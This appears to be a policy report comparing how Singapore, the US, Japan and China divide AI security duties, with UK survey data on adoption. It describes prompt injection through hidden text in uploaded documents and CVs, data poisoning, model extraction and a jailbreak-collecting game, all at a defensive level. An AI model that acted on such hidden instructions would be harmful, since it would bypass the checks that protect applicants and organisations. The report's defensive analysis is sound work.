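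| The database company sends altered results | Supply-chain security: the bank vets the company and requires it to report breaches | Decision Makers agree the contract; Cybersecurity Practitioners do the vetting |
| A reviewer approves a bad application | Human approval: only high-risk cases go to staff, who see the original documents beside the agent's summary | Decision Makers set the threshold; AI Practitioners build the screen |
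| Nobody notices repeated attempts | Logging: the bank records the documents, the agent's steps and its calls to other software | AI Practitioners create the records; Cybersecurity Practitioners review them |

The separate software is the strongest of these controls. It does not depend on the model detecting an attack, so it still works if the hidden text gets past the input checks. Human approval is weaker because the score determines which cases reach a reviewer. If the hidden text lowers the score, no reviewer sees the application. The bank could reduce this problem by also sending staff a random sample of low-risk cases.

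Finally, the bank considers what risk remains. A skilful forgery might still pass the identity check and every other control, and a Decision Maker has to either accept that risk or pay for a better check. The bank should repeat the exercise whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

If the bank had bought the agent, it would need the vendor's help from the start, because it could not map the workflow without knowing which steps the agent takes and which outside services it calls. The vendor would also do most of the work assigned to AI Practitioners, including creating the logs that the bank's security team has to review.

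### What companies asked for in the consultation

The CSA consulted on a draft of the addendum from 22 October to 31 December 2025. In its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike strongly supported the decision to address agents through a risk-based supplement organised by lifecycle.

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, was also favourable. It was pleased that the addendum would not be mandatory. But its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation Feedback* (2025) asked for more help in several places.

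The chamber's most detailed questions were about taint tracing. It asked how companies should detect and follow untrusted data without building expensive new systems, and how important this was compared with other controls. It also asked for guidance on deciding what to trust, because the answer may depend on a company's size and industry. It suggested using methods companies already have, such as classifying data by sensitivity. The invented bank could simply label every uploaded document "untrusted" and require the label to stay with any text the agent copies from it.

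The draft called for "adequate human oversight" as a response to attacks that overwhelm reviewers. The chamber asked what "adequate" meant for irreversible decisions, and how people could oversee agents that act much faster than they do. These questions are hard to answer with a general rule because some actions can wait for review and others can't. A bank can delay opening an account by an hour while someone checks it, but a fraud detection agent that waits an hour to block a payment may be too late. The bank could let that agent block payments without approval, since staff can release them afterwards, and require approval only for actions that staff cannot undo.

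The chamber's other requests included:

- regular penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, especially after a change to the software
- advice on personal data that fits existing cyber security certifications, so that companies do not face new requirements for agents
- a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

The chamber therefore wanted more precise guidance without more obligations. It did not comment on which staff should do each task or which tasks belong to suppliers, although roles had been among the more disputed parts of the UK's draft. Companies may have less reason to object to job roles that they can rearrange internally.

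When the CSA released the final addendum, it thanked its partners in industry, government and other countries. Its announcement does not list the changes it made or explain which requests it turned down, whereas the UK government did both for its Code.

### A second Singaporean framework that includes outside parties

In January 2026, between the consultation and the final addendum, Singapore's media and communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published its own governance framework for agentic AI. The framework covers the responsible use of agents generally, including security. Like the CSA, IMDA wants organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data and to choose the points at which a person must approve an action.

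The main difference in how the two assign duties is that IMDA also divides them among parties outside the organisation. This suits the recruitment example better because that example involves several companies. An employer could use IMDA's framework to settle what it expects from each supplier, then use the CSA's table to assign the remaining work to its own staff. It would have to reconcile the two itself wherever the CSA's "AI Practitioners" include a supplier that IMDA treats separately.

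The CSA takes a wider view in a discussion paper with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, that is also called *Securing Agentic AI*. They describe agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, vendors, businesses, users, regulators and researchers. They argue that conventional controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that turning broad ideas into practical safeguards will take coordinated work. A system owner can instruct its own three groups of staff to cooperate, but it has to persuade or pay everyone else on that list.

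## United States: duties divided among infrastructure, developers and operators

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which divides voluntary duties among five groups. One group is the cloud and computing companies whose machines AI runs on. The UK Code and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's guidelines give these companies no separate role. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile instead lists security outcomes and mostly leaves each organisation to decide who should achieve them.

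### Five groups and five areas of responsibility

The DHS framework covers 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications, healthcare and financial services. Baker McKenzie's *Setting the Standard* summarises it as a matrix of five groups and five areas of responsibility. The table shows the duties of the three groups that build, host or run AI.

| Area | Cloud and computing providers | AI developers | Infrastructure owners and operators |
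|---|---|---|---|
| Securing environments | Vet hardware and software suppliers; manage access; manage physical security | Manage access to models and data; prepare incident response plans | Secure existing IT |
| Responsible design | Report vulnerabilities | Build in security from the start; check that models fit human values | Buy responsibly; assess each use of AI and its risks; add safety mechanisms; set up human oversight |
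| Data governance | Keep data confidential and available | Respect privacy and individual choice; promote the quality of data and outputs | Protect any customer data that goes into setting up or fine-tuning a model; control what data they gather and what they do with it |
| Safe deployment | Test systems | Match access to risk; label AI-generated content; validate uses; inform customers and the public; assess real-world risks; handle vulnerability reports | Maintain basic cyber security; inform consumers and respect their rights; build a culture of safety; train staff |
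| Monitoring | Watch for anomalies; prepare for incidents; set up ways to report harmful activity | Watch models for unusual or hostile activity; identify, communicate and address risks; support independent assessments | Include AI in incident plans; track and share performance data; test periodically and after incidents; measure impact; keep backup systems |

Suppose an electricity company fine-tunes another company's model on household consumption records to forecast demand, using computers rented from a cloud provider. The cloud provider has to keep the records on its machines confidential. The developer of the original model is responsible for the quality of its data and outputs. The electricity company is responsible for protecting the records it uses for fine-tuning.

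In the matrix, all three groups prepare for incidents, protect data and do some kind of testing. Cloud providers and developers both control access, watch for unusual activity and deal with vulnerabilities. This overlap is useful because each company sees a different part of the system, but the matrix does not assign a lead for shared duties. If the forecasting model were attacked, for example, each company might have planned for one of the others to take it offline.

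The groups can also overlap. DHS defines AI developers as entities that "develop, train, and/or enable access to" models or applications, so a cloud provider that sells access to other companies' models is also a developer. The electricity company may be one too, because it trains the model further, although fine-tuning is an operator activity in the matrix.

The other two groups are the public sector and civil society, which includes universities, non-profit organisations and labour unions. Civil society helps develop standards and supports research on topics such as red teaming for infrastructure. Public bodies provide emergency services, fund safety research and develop oversight. These are mostly contributions to policy, and neither group has a duty to secure a particular system unless it also runs one.

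#### Which risks the duties address

CISA, part of DHS, had identified three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. Only attacks on AI systems concern AI security in the narrow sense, so the framework is broader than the UK Code. This is why it includes duties such as labelling AI-generated content, which do little to prevent tampering with a model.

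DHS also ranks risks by the scale of possible harm. At the lowest level, a fault interrupts a service for a local population. Higher levels cover disruption to a whole sector and disruption that spreads between sectors. The highest covers widespread harm to safety or rights, and significant help with making or using weapons. The ranking helps organisations decide what to address first, but most of the duties in the matrix do not depend on it. One exception, described by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), is that developers should support independent assessments of models that present heightened risks to infrastructure.

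### What cloud and computing providers should do

Only the cloud provider can carry out some of these duties. The electricity company cannot stop a technician from removing a disk from the provider's data centre, or inspect the supplier of the provider's processors. The cloud provider may also notice an attack that its customers miss. If an intruder used a stolen password to copy the forecasting model, the forecasts would not change, so the electricity company might see nothing wrong, but the cloud provider could notice a very large file being sent to an unfamiliar address.

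DHS also recommends encryption to reduce the risk of exposing customer data used for training or fine-tuning. The law firm Alston & Bird lists more detailed duties. Cloud providers should:

- scan their infrastructure for threats, or enable customers to scan it
- follow standard procedures for reporting vulnerabilities that could affect the design of models and systems
- work closely with customers on backup plans and networks that keep critical services running
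- agree with customers how to report suspicious activity, using existing channels where appropriate.

The UK Code only recommends that Developers and System Operators write supportive terms into their contracts with cloud companies. Under the DHS framework, an electricity company could point to duties that the government expects of every cloud provider, although it would still need a contract to enforce them.

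The wording leaves cloud providers room to do less. A provider could follow the recommendation on scanning by offering a tool that the electricity company never switches on. Watching for anomalies can also conflict with keeping customers' data confidential. A provider can usually monitor logins and traffic volume without reading the data, but those records would not reveal instructions hidden in a document. The companies that build and run the AI system remain responsible for defending against that kind of attack.

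### No clear duty to retire models or delete data

None of the duties the three law firms describe covers retiring a model or deleting its data. The duty to keep data confidential could reasonably last as long as a provider holds the data, but it does not limit how long the provider can hold it.

If the electricity company replaced its forecasting model, the old version could remain in the cloud provider's backups. The developer might also have kept household records it received while helping with fine-tuning. Each company could assume another was responsible for deleting the data. The UK Code at least assigns Developers and System Operators a duty to delete data when they decommission a system, although it assigns no separate duty to the company that hosts the system.

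### Who wrote the framework and whether it is still in use

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Its members included the heads of leading technology and infrastructure companies, as well as people from government and civil society. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, the board concluded that each layer of the AI supply chain needed clear guidance. DHS then wrote the framework in consultation with the board.

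Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the work and that all 23 board members supported the result (Federal News Network, *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*). He expected members to follow the guidelines in their own organisations and encourage others to do so. The companies' involvement probably made the duties more practical. It may also have made them lighter, since developers need to label AI-generated content only where technically feasible and "commercially reasonable".

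Mayorkas hoped the board would continue under President Trump, but it lasted less than four months after the framework's publication. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, the acting secretary dismissed all members of DHS advisory committees. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the decision "brash and shortsighted" because no replacements were ready. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board itself from 7 March, under an order to reduce the federal bureaucracy.

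The same notice abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum for government and infrastructure companies. Mayorkas had planned to work with those companies to adapt the framework to each sector, so DHS lost one of the main forums for that work as well as the framework's advisers.

Mayorkas also predicted that the framework would endure, and there is some evidence that it has. In September 2025, six months after the end of the board that was supposed to spread it, CISA's *Partner AI Publications* still listed the framework. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, gives the framework's status as "adopted" in its entry *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*. But neither page shows that companies were using the framework in 2026, and a document can stay on a government website long after officials stop promoting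 it. CISA has since worked with allied agencies on separate guidance for AI in industrial equipment.

### The actors in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of every kind. It groups the people involved with AI, whom it calls AI actors, mainly by the tasks they perform. There are ten groups of tasks:

- design
- development
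- deployment
- operation and monitoring
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- human factors, such as making a system usable
- expertise in the field where the system will be used
- impact assessment
- procurement
- governance and oversight.

NIST also lists end users, affected people and communities, the general public, third parties such as vendors, and bodies that offer guidance, such as trade associations. It has no separate group for cloud providers, which would probably count as third parties.

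The list describes who takes part but does not assign security duties to each group. In the recruitment example, procurement would cover the employer's staff who buy the tool, and development would cover engineers at both the model maker and the software firm. NIST does not specify which engineers should protect the weights, but it recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it, which makes it harder for a team to overlook its own mistakes.

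The framework's main part is a list of outcomes, including clear, documented roles for managing AI risks and a process for decommissioning systems safely. Each organisation has to decide which actors are responsible for each outcome. NIST was revising the framework in December 2025.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST addresses security more specifically in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework has 106 outcomes, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

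The profile considers each outcome from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It gives each outcome a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3 for each angle. NIST stresses that priority 3 outcomes, which it calls "foundational", are still important.

The profile is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, whether built in-house or bought. The table lists the outcomes most relevant to the division of duties, and each one's priority for securing AI systems.

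| Outcome | Priority | What the draft adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security roles are clear and enforced | 3 | Make a person responsible for an AI system's actions; each organisation decides who |
| Suppliers, customers and partners have agreed roles | 3 | Use a list of AI components to improve transparency and accountability |
| Contracts include security requirements | 2 | Consider the supply chain for data as well as software and hardware |
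| Suppliers take part in incident planning | 2 | Use the same methods as for other software |
| Plans cover what happens after a contract ends | 3 | Check the terms on data ownership and use before using a service |
| Systems and data are managed throughout their lifecycle | 1 | Maintain data quality so that mistakes do not spread |

The draft therefore tells an organisation to assign responsibility but rarely specifies who should hold it. Megas and colleagues state that it is "up to each organization" to determine its priorities and how to achieve the outcomes. They mostly conclude that standard cyber security practices apply when dividing work between a customer and its suppliers. This is weak guidance for AI, because a customer often cannot inspect the model or its training data.

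The draft also gives clear roles priority 1 when AI defends a network, but only priority 3 when the aim is to secure the AI system itself. For network defence, it advises organisations to assign responsibility for actions such as automatically blocking traffic. But an AI system that balances the load on a power grid also takes actions with serious consequences, so the electricity company has just as much reason to name someone responsible for it.

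For the retirement stage, the advice about ending a contract is sensible but incomplete. The electricity company could learn whether a supplier may keep its data by reading the terms in advance. However, the entry does not advise the company to demand deletion of a model fine-tuned on that data, or to get proof that it was deleted.

NIST closed the comment period on 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the comments as under review and had no newer draft. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes as President Trump's attempt to rebrand AI. The new name does not mean that the profile is for more powerful systems.

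NIST is also developing more practical sets of controls for particular uses, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running several AI agents. These are meant to help both users and developers, and could clarify what each should do.

### Whether to leave the division of duties to contracts

If a government framework does not assign a task to a particular company, the companies have to divide the work themselves, usually in a contract. This lets them fit the arrangement to the customer, since an electricity company that runs its own data centre has different needs from a small clinic that rents everything. A contract can also give the customer rights that a voluntary code alone does not, such as a named person to call during an attack, a deadline for installing a patch and compensation if the supplier misses it.

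Contracts can also change faster than government documents. NIST has spent most of a year considering comments on its draft profile, while a customer and supplier could add terms about a new kind of AI agent in a few weeks. The profile's outcomes can help organisations explain to vendors what they expect.

However, this approach works best for customers with bargaining power. A large bank may persuade a model maker to disclose its security tests, but a small employer will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The customer also has to know what to ask for. An employer that has never heard of data poisoning is unlikely to request records of training sources.

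A contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. The electricity company might have an agreement with a software vendor but none with the cloud provider or model maker that the vendor uses. It could require the vendor to pass its terms on to those suppliers, but the vendor may not be able to persuade them to accept them. Volunteers who maintain a free software library may have no contract with anyone. During an attack, these organisations may need to exchange evidence within hours.

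Existing arrangements do not seem to have settled who is responsible for what during AI incidents. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying coordination and responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users among the work still to be done. This does not prove that contracts are to blame for the lack of clarity.

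Sharing information through an industry body could help companies that have no contract with each other. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that DHS lead the creation of an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI. A cloud provider could use it to warn infrastructure operators about an attack it had seen on a customer.

The stronger case is for a government to set default duties that companies can change by contract. A small customer would then start with a reasonable division of work instead of having to draft one from scratch, and a supplier that wanted to do less would have to say so. Infrastructure companies could start from the DHS matrix, but they would need to name a leader for each shared duty and add terms on deleting data and retired models.

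## Japan and China: duties set out by business role

Japan's government has written separate default security duties for businesses that develop AI, provide it to others or use it at work. China's national cybersecurity standards committee also began with separate guidance for developers, service providers and users, but rearranged it by lifecycle stage a year later. Both countries' guidance is voluntary, although some of it overlaps with binding laws.

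### Japan's guidelines for business

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published the *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024, combining three earlier sets of guidelines. They issued the current version, 1.2, on 31 March 2026. The ministries chose voluntary guidelines because laws take time to catch up with technology, and because detailed legal obligations might discourage innovation.

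Ten principles apply to every business that develops, provides or uses AI, including public bodies. Each business should put seven of them into practice itself: respect for people, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect businesses to work with the rest of society on the other three: education, fair competition and innovation. Separate chapters add duties for each role. The security duties in these chapters are plain instructions. Like those in the 2023 international guidelines, they are not divided into requirements and recommendations.

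#### Who has each role

A developer builds AI models or systems, including for research, and is responsible for maintaining a model's performance after release. A provider builds AI into a product, service or business process and supplies the result to others. A business user uses AI in its work. In the recruitment example, the model maker is a developer and the employer is a business user. The software firm is a provider, and probably also a developer, because it trains the model further.

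The employer would apparently still be a business user if it ran the tool on its own servers, since the ministries expect business users to operate systems where necessary. Under the UK Code, the employer would be a System Operator, with duties to test the tool and keep logs. In Japan, a department can also have its own role. If the employer's IT department built a tool for the recruitment team, IT could be the provider and the recruiters the business user.

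The guidelines give no duties to companies that only supply data. The ministries assume that whoever develops, provides or uses the AI is responsible for the data. The software firm would therefore be responsible for the old CVs it bought, even if the data supplier had failed to notice that someone had tampered with them. This avoids a problem in the UK Code, where a Data Custodian has to judge a system it knows little about. But the supplier may be the only company able to prevent the tampering, and the software firm would need a contract to require it to.

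The guidelines also exclude people who use AI outside work and people who are affected by AI but don't use it, such as job applicants. The ministries ask businesses to look after these groups. For example, an employer that uses AI to help evaluate someone should tell that person, have a human make the judgement, and explain the judgement on request. The UK Code, by contrast, gives even consumers a duty to protect sensitive data.

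#### The security principle in each role

Under the common security principle, every business should take measures that are reasonable given the technology of the time to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. It should also check that connections between systems work properly, keep up with new kinds of attack and recognise that it cannot remove every vulnerability. The table shows what the ministries add for each role.

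| Role | Duties under the security principle | Other duties that help with security |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build in security throughout development; identify what needs attention at each step as new attacks appear | Control access to training data; check that a model it adapts is authentic; keep records of development |
| Provider | Build in security throughout provision; follow new attacks and deal with vulnerabilities | Keep to the uses the developer intended; tell users about foreseeable risks, failures and updates |
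| Business user | Follow the provider's security instructions; avoid improperly entering confidential information | Keep to the uses the provider intended; check that the system works as specified |

The business user's duties are realistic for a small employer, but they depend on the provider's instructions. If the software firm never mentioned that a CV can contain hidden instructions, the employer could follow all the firm's advice and still be vulnerable. Under the common principle, the employer should also take reasonable measures of its own, but it may not know which.

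The ministries also expect business users to tell the provider when the conditions in which they use a system change. An employer that connected the recruitment tool to its personnel files could tell the software firm, which could then warn the employer about the danger or suggest narrower permissions. The UK Code's duties to share information mostly run the other way, from provider to user.

When responsibility is unclear, businesses should settle it through contracts or voluntary commitments, and each should appoint someone to be accountable. As with the US frameworks, a small customer may have little say in the contract.

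### Japan's technical guidance on AI security

The security duties in the business guidelines are brief because the ministries put practical methods in the appendix (outline of the appendix, 2026). The ministries also refer readers to the 2023 international guidelines and to a newer document by the communications ministry alone, *Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI* (2026). The communications ministry finalised this document on 27 March 2026 and published it only in Japanese, according to its notice *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026).

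The technical guidelines are for developers and providers, not business users. They mainly cover large language models and systems built on them. The communications ministry left out AI agents because the technology was changing too fast for it to identify their particular threats reliably. Three months later, Singapore published its advice on securing agents, which a Japanese company that builds them could use in the meantime.

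The ministry concentrates on prompt injection and denial-of-service attacks because an attacker can carry out either just by entering a prompt. In a denial-of-service attack, someone sends requests that need so much computing that the system slows down or stops. The attacker may also want to run up the provider's bill or use up the requests that the model maker allows the provider.

| Attack | Main measures for developers | Main measures for providers |
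|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Train the model to follow safety rules and to put trusted instructions first | Set restrictions in the system prompt; check inputs, outside material and outputs; limit permissions |
| Denial of service | The same training | Set restrictions in the system prompt; check inputs |
| Data poisoning | The same training; check that training data is reliable | Check outputs; check the reliability of any data used for training |
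| Tampered model | None listed | Check that the underlying model is trustworthy |
| Model extraction | None listed | Withhold word probabilities; limit the rate of queries |

Providers have most of the duties. This makes sense for indirect prompt injection, because the software firm controls the recruitment tool's permissions and inputs. The ministry also tells providers to keep passwords and API keys out of the system prompt, where an attacker might get the model to output them.

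The division is less convincing for model extraction, because an attacker can query the model maker's own API without going through the software firm, and only the model maker would see those queries. The ministry partly deals with this by including rate limits among the basic measures for both roles. Tampered models raise a similar problem. A provider should check the information that the model maker publishes, but the main guidelines, unlike the UK Code, do not call for the model maker to publish cryptographic hashes.

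Developers can use public research to test their models. The National Institute of Informatics runs *Ailbreak*, an online game that collects attacks on language models. When the ministry published the guidelines, the game had produced about 58,000 records, including 8,911 successful attacks. Real attackers may be more skilled than the players, but developers can learn from the records many ways to get round a model's rules.

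The ministry wants each organisation to choose reasonable measures for its own situation, and cautions that it does not intend to decide who is responsible for a particular threat. An employer therefore could not use the table alone to prove that the software firm was at fault for an attack, but it could copy the measures into a contract to give both companies something definite to check.

#### Requests for firmer duties

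The ministry received 52 submissions on its draft, according to its published replies. Fourteen came from organisations, including technology companies such as Fujitsu, Toshiba and Amazon Web Services. The Nippon Association of Consumer Specialists challenged the voluntary approach most directly. In its opinion on the draft (2026), the association asked the government to eventually make minimum security measures compulsory, because consumers cannot easily detect a data leak or an impersonation themselves.

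The association also wanted a common format for developers and providers to share security information, and a clear way to tell users about a fault in the underlying system. The final guidelines are still voluntary and set up neither. The business guidelines ask developers and providers to pass on information about risks and failures, but leave the format to the companies. A provider that uses models from several developers might therefore receive the same kind of warning in several forms, or miss one.

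### Binding law and the end of a system's life in Japan

Japan also has an AI law, passed in 2025, but it adds little to companies' security duties. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, and the law contains no penalties. That article asks companies to actively use AI and requires them to cooperate with government policy. In July 2026 the government promised to review the law continuously, so this could change.

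Separate laws make some of the advice compulsory. The ministries tell businesses to obey the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which requires companies to keep personal data secure. An employer that carelessly exposed applicants' details through an AI tool could break this law even though the guidelines are voluntary. No equivalent law specifically requires the software firm to check CVs for hidden instructions or train its model to resist them.

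Following the technical guidelines may also have a legal benefit. Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects information as a trade secret only if it is useful, not publicly known, and managed as a secret by its owner. The communications ministry believes that confidential data can still meet the last condition after a leak if the AI system had the recommended protections and managed the data properly. This gives business users a reason to ask for the measures when they buy a system, although the document assigns them no duties.

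Neither document has a stage for retiring a system. The business guidelines divide a developer's work into data preparation, development and post-development work. For providers, they cover putting a system in place and running the service, and for business users, they cover only use. The provision closest to disposal is an instruction to developers to handle other people's personal data lawfully throughout the AI's lifecycle.

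The personal information law helps a little by directing companies to try to delete personal data promptly once they no longer need it. But the law does not clearly cover model weights, system prompts or the credentials that connect a tool to other software, so the employer would need to address those in its contract.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 1.0 of the country's framework on 9 September 2024. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) translates it as "safety", while *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) uses "security". The framework covers both, including bias, harmful content and the misuse of AI as well as stolen models, poisoned data and supply chain attacks.

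Version 1.0 has separate guidance for model developers, service providers, users in key areas and general users. Key areas include government departments, critical information infrastructure and work that directly affects public safety or health. The table includes only the advice that helps protect AI systems from attack.

| Group | Security advice in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Secure the training environment; use data from clear sources; test regularly; keep earlier versions so that a commercial product can return to one |
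| Service providers | Monitor risks in real time; assess whether the product can keep working under attack; report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities |
| Users in key areas | Audit systems regularly; use strong passwords and multi-factor login; limit access to data and back it up; be ready to switch to manual work |
| General users | Choose products from reputable providers; avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily; watch for cyberattacks |

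Dividing users into two groups is useful because a hospital and a person using a chatbot at home should not have the same duties. Japan's guidelines would class both the hospital and a small shop as business users, with duties that vary only because each should consider its own risks. TC260 expects the hospital to have its own security controls and a way to keep working if the AI fails.

However, the framework divides users by the field in which they use AI, which is not always a good guide to the danger. The employer in the recruitment example would probably be a general user, even if its tool could open thousands of personnel files, while a hospital chatbot that only gave directions to the car park would come under the stricter guidance for key areas. The employer would do better to follow that guidance too, although the framework does not require this.

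Service providers should also review the developer's statement of responsibilities to trace responsibility through every model a product uses. If the software firm's model came from a company that had adapted someone else's, the statement could help the firm learn whom to contact after an attack. But the firm might not be able to use it to identify who caused the fault, because poisoning can happen at any stage of training.

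#### The change to lifecycle stages

TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The new version replaced the separate guidance for each group with recommendations for each stage of the lifecycle, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, also describes a move to governance across the full lifecycle.

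SESEC argues that the new arrangement leaves fewer gaps and better fits the way companies develop and use AI. A list organised by stage can show a team what to do next, and it may reveal a task missing from every group's guidance. But several companies can take part in one stage. At deployment, for example, the software firm configures the recruitment tool, the employer connects it to its files, and either could test it. Unless a recommendation also names a role, each company might leave the task to the other. The UK Code avoids this by organising its principles by stage and naming roles within them.

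Version 2.0 also sets five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's capability and where and how widely people use it. This could correct the weakness in the earlier division of users, because a powerful tool with many users could receive a higher level even outside the key areas. TC260 has invited experts to help write a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications, which could make the levels easier to apply consistently.

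### The binding rules behind China's framework

Version 2.0 is not binding either. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats it as soft guidance at a time when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is holding back new binding rules. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that Version 2.0 was prepared under the regulator's guidance and may give early notice of later standards and regulations. A company that ignored it might therefore have more work to do later.

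Some of the advice in version 1.0 already overlaps with law.

| Advice in version 1.0 | Related legal duty |
|---|---|
| Service providers report security incidents | The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to report incidents and keep network logs for at least six months |
| Developers protect data from leaks and loss | The Data Security Law requires organisations that handle data to set up security procedures and train staff |
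| Users in key areas back up data | The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to back up important systems and databases |
| Developers use data from clear and lawful sources | The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require lawful sources for training data |

The Interim Measures also require service providers to protect users' inputs and usage records. The Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They would cover a public chatbot, but probably not a recruitment tool that only an employer's own staff could use. The data and cybersecurity laws would still apply to that tool.

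These laws do not make all of the framework's security advice compulsory. For example, they do not generally require developers to be able to return a model to an earlier version. General users have the least to do, and most of the advice to them is ordinary caution. A person who typed a confidential document into a chatbot would not break the law merely by ignoring the framework, but might break an employer's rules or a separate duty of secrecy.

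In version 1.0, TC260 told developers to handle user data properly when they withdraw a product. This goes further than Japan's business guidelines, but TC260 gave no method for deleting the data and did not mention model weights. It also gave the task to developers, although the service provider may hold most of the users' conversations.

The Personal Information Protection Law is more definite. A company must delete personal information when it stops providing the product or service, or no longer needs the information for its original purpose. If deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop using the information except to store it and keep it secure. That exception could matter for AI, because removing one person's details from a trained model is often very hard. The law does not specify whether continuing to use such a model counts as using the person's information.

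## Whether organisations follow voluntary codes, and when governments turn to law

Two official surveys show how many UK businesses have any security practices for AI, but neither measures how many follow the UK Code. The first came before the draft Code, and the second, in late 2025, covered awareness of two related codes but not this one. Without an adoption rate, the government cannot show whether its voluntary approach is working.

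### What businesses report about AI security

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) found that 47% of the 239 surveyed businesses already using AI had no security practices specific to AI. The government published this finding with its consultation. IFF Research conducted the survey by telephone between 10 January and 13 February 2024, interviewing 350 businesses that were using AI or planning to, 50 from each of seven groups of industries.

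DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) included questions about AI for the first time. Its interviews took place between August and December 2025.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses in the sample | 350, in selected industries | 2,112, weighted to represent UK businesses |
| Who answered the question on AI security | The 239 already using AI | Those using, adopting or considering AI (31% of businesses) |
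| What the question covered | Practices "explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy" | Practices to manage the risks of using AI |
| Had such practices | 40% | 24% |
| Other answers | 47% did not; 13% were unsure | 38% planned them within a year; 31% had no plans |

The fall from 40% to 24% does not show that security got worse. The later question went to businesses that were only considering AI, which had less reason to have practices in place. The businesses in the earlier sample were also unusually careful about security. Of these, 29% said they followed Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that certifies basic protections, compared with 5% in a broader official survey from 2023. IFF Research did not weight its results, and DSIT warns that they do not represent all businesses.

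The 2025 figure is therefore the better guide, and it implies that about 7% of all UK businesses had security practices for AI. Many of the rest did not need them, since 45% of businesses considered AI irrelevant to their work. The survey excludes sole traders and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it provides no figure for councils or hospitals.

A business that answered yes may still follow little of the UK Code. In the 2024 survey, interviewers asked the 150 businesses that had AI security practices, or intended to have them, to summarise them. The most common answer, given by 27%, was "firewalls for AI", while 29% did not know. Only 2% mentioned staff training, which the Code requires. The 2025 question is even broader, because a rule against pasting confidential files into a chatbot would count as managing the risks of AI.

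In 2024, only 31% of businesses that bought ready-made AI products had specific practices, compared with 63% of those that paid another company to develop their AI, although the second group included just 35 businesses. The most common reasons businesses gave for having no practices were that they had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it (14%), and that they did not use AI for anything sensitive (14%).

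### Awareness of similar codes

The government published codes on software security and cyber governance in spring 2025, a few months after the AI Code. By the end of that year, 22% of businesses recognised the software code when an interviewer named it, and 16% recognised the governance code. About half of large businesses recognised each one. More businesses recognised the new software code than Cyber Essentials (17%), which is over ten years old, so some people may have claimed to recognise a name that sounded official.

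Businesses that know about government cyber security guidance often do not act on it. Among those that had heard of at least one piece of guidance, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier.

A business can also meet a scheme's requirements without joining it. DSIT found that 24% of businesses had controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, though only 5% said they followed the scheme. The same is probably true of the AI Code, much of which repeats ordinary good practice, such as testing software and restricting access. A useful measure of adoption would have to cover particular provisions, for example whether a company that trains models records the source and date of its public data.

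Pressure from customers and insurers seems to encourage organisations to adopt voluntary schemes. Among large businesses, the share following Cyber Essentials rose from 21% to 35% in a year, while the share requiring it of their suppliers rose from 10% to 26%. One small technology business was looking into certification "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said cyber insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it.

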